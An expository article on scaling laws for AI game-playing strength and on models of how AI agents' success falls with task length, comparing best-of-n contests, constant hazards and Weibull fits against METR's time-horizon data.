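In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and calculated Elo ratings from 1,024 games per pairing, with each snapshot playing black in half of them.

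Jones then took the highest rating reached with each amount of training compute, the number of calculations used in training. Between random play and perfect play, this rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Jones describes this as an agent with twice its opponent's compute winning about 2/3 of games. His toy model predicts the same win rate if each unit of compute gives one random draw.

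The agreement is only approximate. In the toy model, ten times the compute gives odds of 10 to 1, or 400 points. A gain of 500 points from the same increase means odds of 17.8 to 1, so strength grows as compute to the power 1.25. Doubling the compute then gives odds of 2.38 to 1, a win probability of 70%. A hundred times the compute gives odds of 316 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 in the toy model.

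A straight line on a plot of Elo against the logarithm of compute shows that strength follows a power law, but the toy model also requires the exponent to be 1. We could make the model fit the data by assuming that the number of draws grows faster than compute, but then it would fit any slope and predict nothing.

Jones also varied the compute that programs used during a game. On the 9×9 board, a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in compute during play. If the 500-point slope applies there too, a tenfold increase in compute during play adds about 425 points, which is closer to the toy model. This is somewhat plausible because searching more moves resembles taking more draws, but the estimate relies on two rounded figures from one game.

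Jones suggests that each program might have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that whichever program picks the better strategy wins. But he says the match can only be considered "serendipity" on his evidence, and he hopes to see other games tested.

### Exponents in other games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four, Pentago and Oware. They also found power laws, but with smaller exponents. The table converts the exponents to Elo points and win probabilities.

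| Game | Resource | Exponent | Elo points per tenfold increase | Win probability with twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | Draws | 1 | 400 | 67% |
| Hex | Training compute | 1.25 | 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four | Training compute | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | Training compute | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Oware | Training compute | 0.37 | 148 | 56% |
| Connect Four | Network size | 0.88 | 352 | 65% |
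| Pentago | Network size | 0.87 | 348 | 65% |
| Oware | Network size | 0.75 | 300 | 63% |

The Oware figures are the least reliable, because the largest networks failed to train properly. Neumann and Gros put the exponent for Jones's data at about 1.3 and say the reason for the difference is unclear. It could be the choice of games, or that Jones varied the depth of his networks as well as their width. They also expect other training settings to affect the exponents, and regard the power law as their main finding. So other games also show the power law, but not the 2/3 rule for compute.

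Neumann and Gros's weakest Connect Four program rated almost 1,200 points below a perfect player, which means it would win about one game in 1,000. Several programs never beat the perfect player, so a direct comparison gave them a rating of minus infinity. Neumann and Gros solved this by adding intermediate opponents, which were versions of the perfect player weakened to various degrees. This barely changed the exponent for network size.

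*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also describes these results as power laws in Bradley–Terry strength. It illustrates strength with a lottery, which it credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each player gets as many tickets as its strength, and one randomly drawn ticket decides the winner. No one in the lottery searches for anything or improves an outcome, but the odds are the same as if each player had kept the best of that many draws, so win rates alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

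### Task length as a contest

In 2025, the research organization METR published a study of how AI models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It measured length by the time a human needs, and used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. For each AI model, METR fitted a logistic curve,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the task's length and h is the *50% time horizon*, the length at which the AI model succeeds half the time. The slope β determines how quickly success falls. Doubling the length divides the odds of success by $2^\beta$.

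In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Hilton explains this curve with a version of the Hex toy model. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to include a very hard one. Hilton approximates the difficulty of the whole task by that of its hardest subtask. The task gets $n_T$ random draws and the AI model gets $n_M$ draws from the same distribution. The AI model succeeds if its highest draw beats the task's highest, which has probability $n_M/(n_M+n_T)$. If $n_T$ is proportional to the task's length, this is METR's curve with a slope of exactly 1, so doubling the length halves the odds of success.

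Hilton obtained the slopes by running METR's code. The slopes for 14 AI models averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for an early version of GPT-3.5. Twelve of the 14 were below 1. The slope for humans attempting the same kinds of task was 0.56.

Hilton's explanation for the low slopes is that human time is only a noisy measure of $n_T$, and noise flattens the curve, as it does when a judge makes errors. An analysis that METR published in March 2026 lets us estimate how much. It suggests that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. If the errors in log length have variance v, and the tasks extend far enough on both sides of the horizon, a true slope of 1 becomes

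$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi^2/3}{\pi^2/3+v}}.$$

This gives about 0.92 for tasks with one timed attempt and 0.87 for tasks with only an estimate, so noise could explain much of the average shortfall. But for noise alone to produce a slope of 0.71, it would have to be so large that only 80% of lengths were within a factor of 10. For the human slope, the factor would be about 30, though the human curve also combines people of different abilities, which makes it shallower.

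### Slopes after METR's revisions

Hilton's fits are now mainly of historical interest. They cover AI models no newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their slopes are probably a little too low because METR's code at the time penalized steep slopes. METR removed the penalty in March 2026, calling it a mistake that had made every curve slightly too shallow.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted the same type of curve to METR's original 170 tasks and to an expanded set of 228. The table shows slopes calculated from the reciprocals Zhao reports.

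| AI model | Slope, 170 tasks | Slope, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.61 |

GPT-5's slope falls from 1.11 to 0.79 when the tasks change, so a slope near 1 on one set of tasks is weak evidence for Hilton's contest. AI models with very long horizons have the lowest slopes, but the data also constrain their curves least. METR notes that none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours, and that occasional failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Those figures imply that its slope rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.9.

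Hilton also made a weaker prediction, that different AI models should have similar slopes on the same tasks, which has done better. METR tested how well several types of curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and the most accurate was a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model. METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 under this fit imply a common slope of about 0.84.

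### Ord's constant hazard

Hilton was responding to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), which proposed a simpler explanation. If an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need, and any failure ruins the whole task, then its success rate is $2^{-t/h}$, where $t$ is the task's length and $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is a *constant hazard*, as in radioactive decay. An agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-day tasks.

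| Task length | Success rate in Hilton's contest | Success rate with constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 91% | 93% |
| One quarter of the horizon | 80% | 84% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 20% | 6% |
| Ten times the horizon | 9% | 0.1% |

Ord argued that his curve fits about as well as METR's and is more plausible in advance because it has one free parameter instead of two. Hilton replied that the contest also removes a parameter, by fixing the slope at 1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The contest predicts 0.25 and a constant hazard predicts 0.32, but Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

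Hilton pointed out that the constant-hazard model leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors, while the contest model leaves out failures on subtasks other than the hardest. Ord liked the idea of varying difficulty but found it strange to compare only the highest draws. He thought it more natural for an agent to face the subtasks one by one, with a different chance of passing each. He called his own model a null hypothesis and expected something better to replace it.

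The two models are closely related. In Hilton's contest, the AI model's best draw has to beat every subtask. Suppose it instead takes $n_M$ fresh draws for each subtask. It then passes each with probability $n_M/(n_M+1)$, independently of the others, and its chance of passing all of them is

$$\left(\frac{n_M}{n_M+1}\right)^{n_T},$$

which is a constant hazard. With 100 draws, it has an even chance of completing 100 subtasks in Hilton's contest but only about 70 if it draws afresh each time. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an AI model that handles one subtask well is more likely to handle the next one well too.

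### Different mechanisms with the same curve

A constant hazard can even produce Hilton's curve exactly. Suppose that every task has a constant hazard, but some tasks are harder per minute than others. If the failure rate λ is exponentially distributed across tasks with mean 1/h, the average success rate at length t is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,h e^{-\lambda h}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+t/h}.$$

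This is a logistic curve in log length with a slope of 1, and it involves no best draws. Zhao shows that suitable mixtures of constant hazards can also produce any slope below 1. So even a perfectly measured logistic curve with the predicted slope would be consistent with best-of-n selection but would not show that selection caused it.

The growth of time horizons doesn't settle the question either. In METR's 2025 data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. Ord noted that a steadily falling hazard would explain why these figures are so similar. But in Hilton's contest, doubling an AI model's draws also doubles both horizons, and any mechanism that leaves the slope unchanged multiplies both by the same factor.

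In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. The physician and researcher Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves, which have a parameter that equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is lower if the hazard falls over time. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, so Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

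That conclusion doesn't follow from the curve alone. If tasks differ in difficulty, the ones an agent can still complete at great lengths tend to have low failure rates, so the average hazard falls even if the hazard within each task is constant. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that a logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, for example, is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

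It is also unclear whether the logistic curve is the right one. Hamilton found that it fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, and METR found that the two predict unseen results about equally well. But they can give very different estimates for high success rates. In Ord's example, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve.

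A good fit to average success rates can also hide patterns in individual results. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec found that the errors of METR's logistic model were correlated between AI models and between tasks. He fitted an alternative in which an agent must complete a series of steps, each with its own chance of success. The alternative removed the correlations between AI models but not those between tasks.

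### Evidence from repeated runs

Repeating the same task gives information that a single success curve doesn't. Suppose an AI model makes two attempts at a task at its 50% horizon. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, both succeed 25% of the time. If the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, both succeed 50% of the time. In Hilton's contest, both succeed 33% of the time if the task keeps the same hardest subtask and the model takes new draws for each attempt.

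Constant hazards with exponentially distributed rates also give a 33% chance of two successes at the horizon. At four times the horizon, the chance is 6.7% in Hilton's contest and 11.1% with the constant hazards. Telling these two mechanisms apart would take many long tasks.

Zhao's fits to METR's repeated runs imply a figure between 39% and 45% at the horizon for the ten AI models with the longest horizons on the expanded task set. Results therefore seem to depend more on the particular task than either mechanism predicts. This could be because the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI model. It could also be because an AI model has much the same strengths and weaknesses in every run, so repeated runs aren't really new draws.

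The evidence is tentative. Zhao's main analysis rules out a constant hazard for nine of the ten AI models, but the analysis restricted to tasks that humans had completed under timed conditions rules it out for none. Runs launched together might also share errors, which would make them agree more often. Zhao argues that we need experiments that observe the same task at several lengths, for example by giving an agent progressively longer portions of it and repeating each portion many times.
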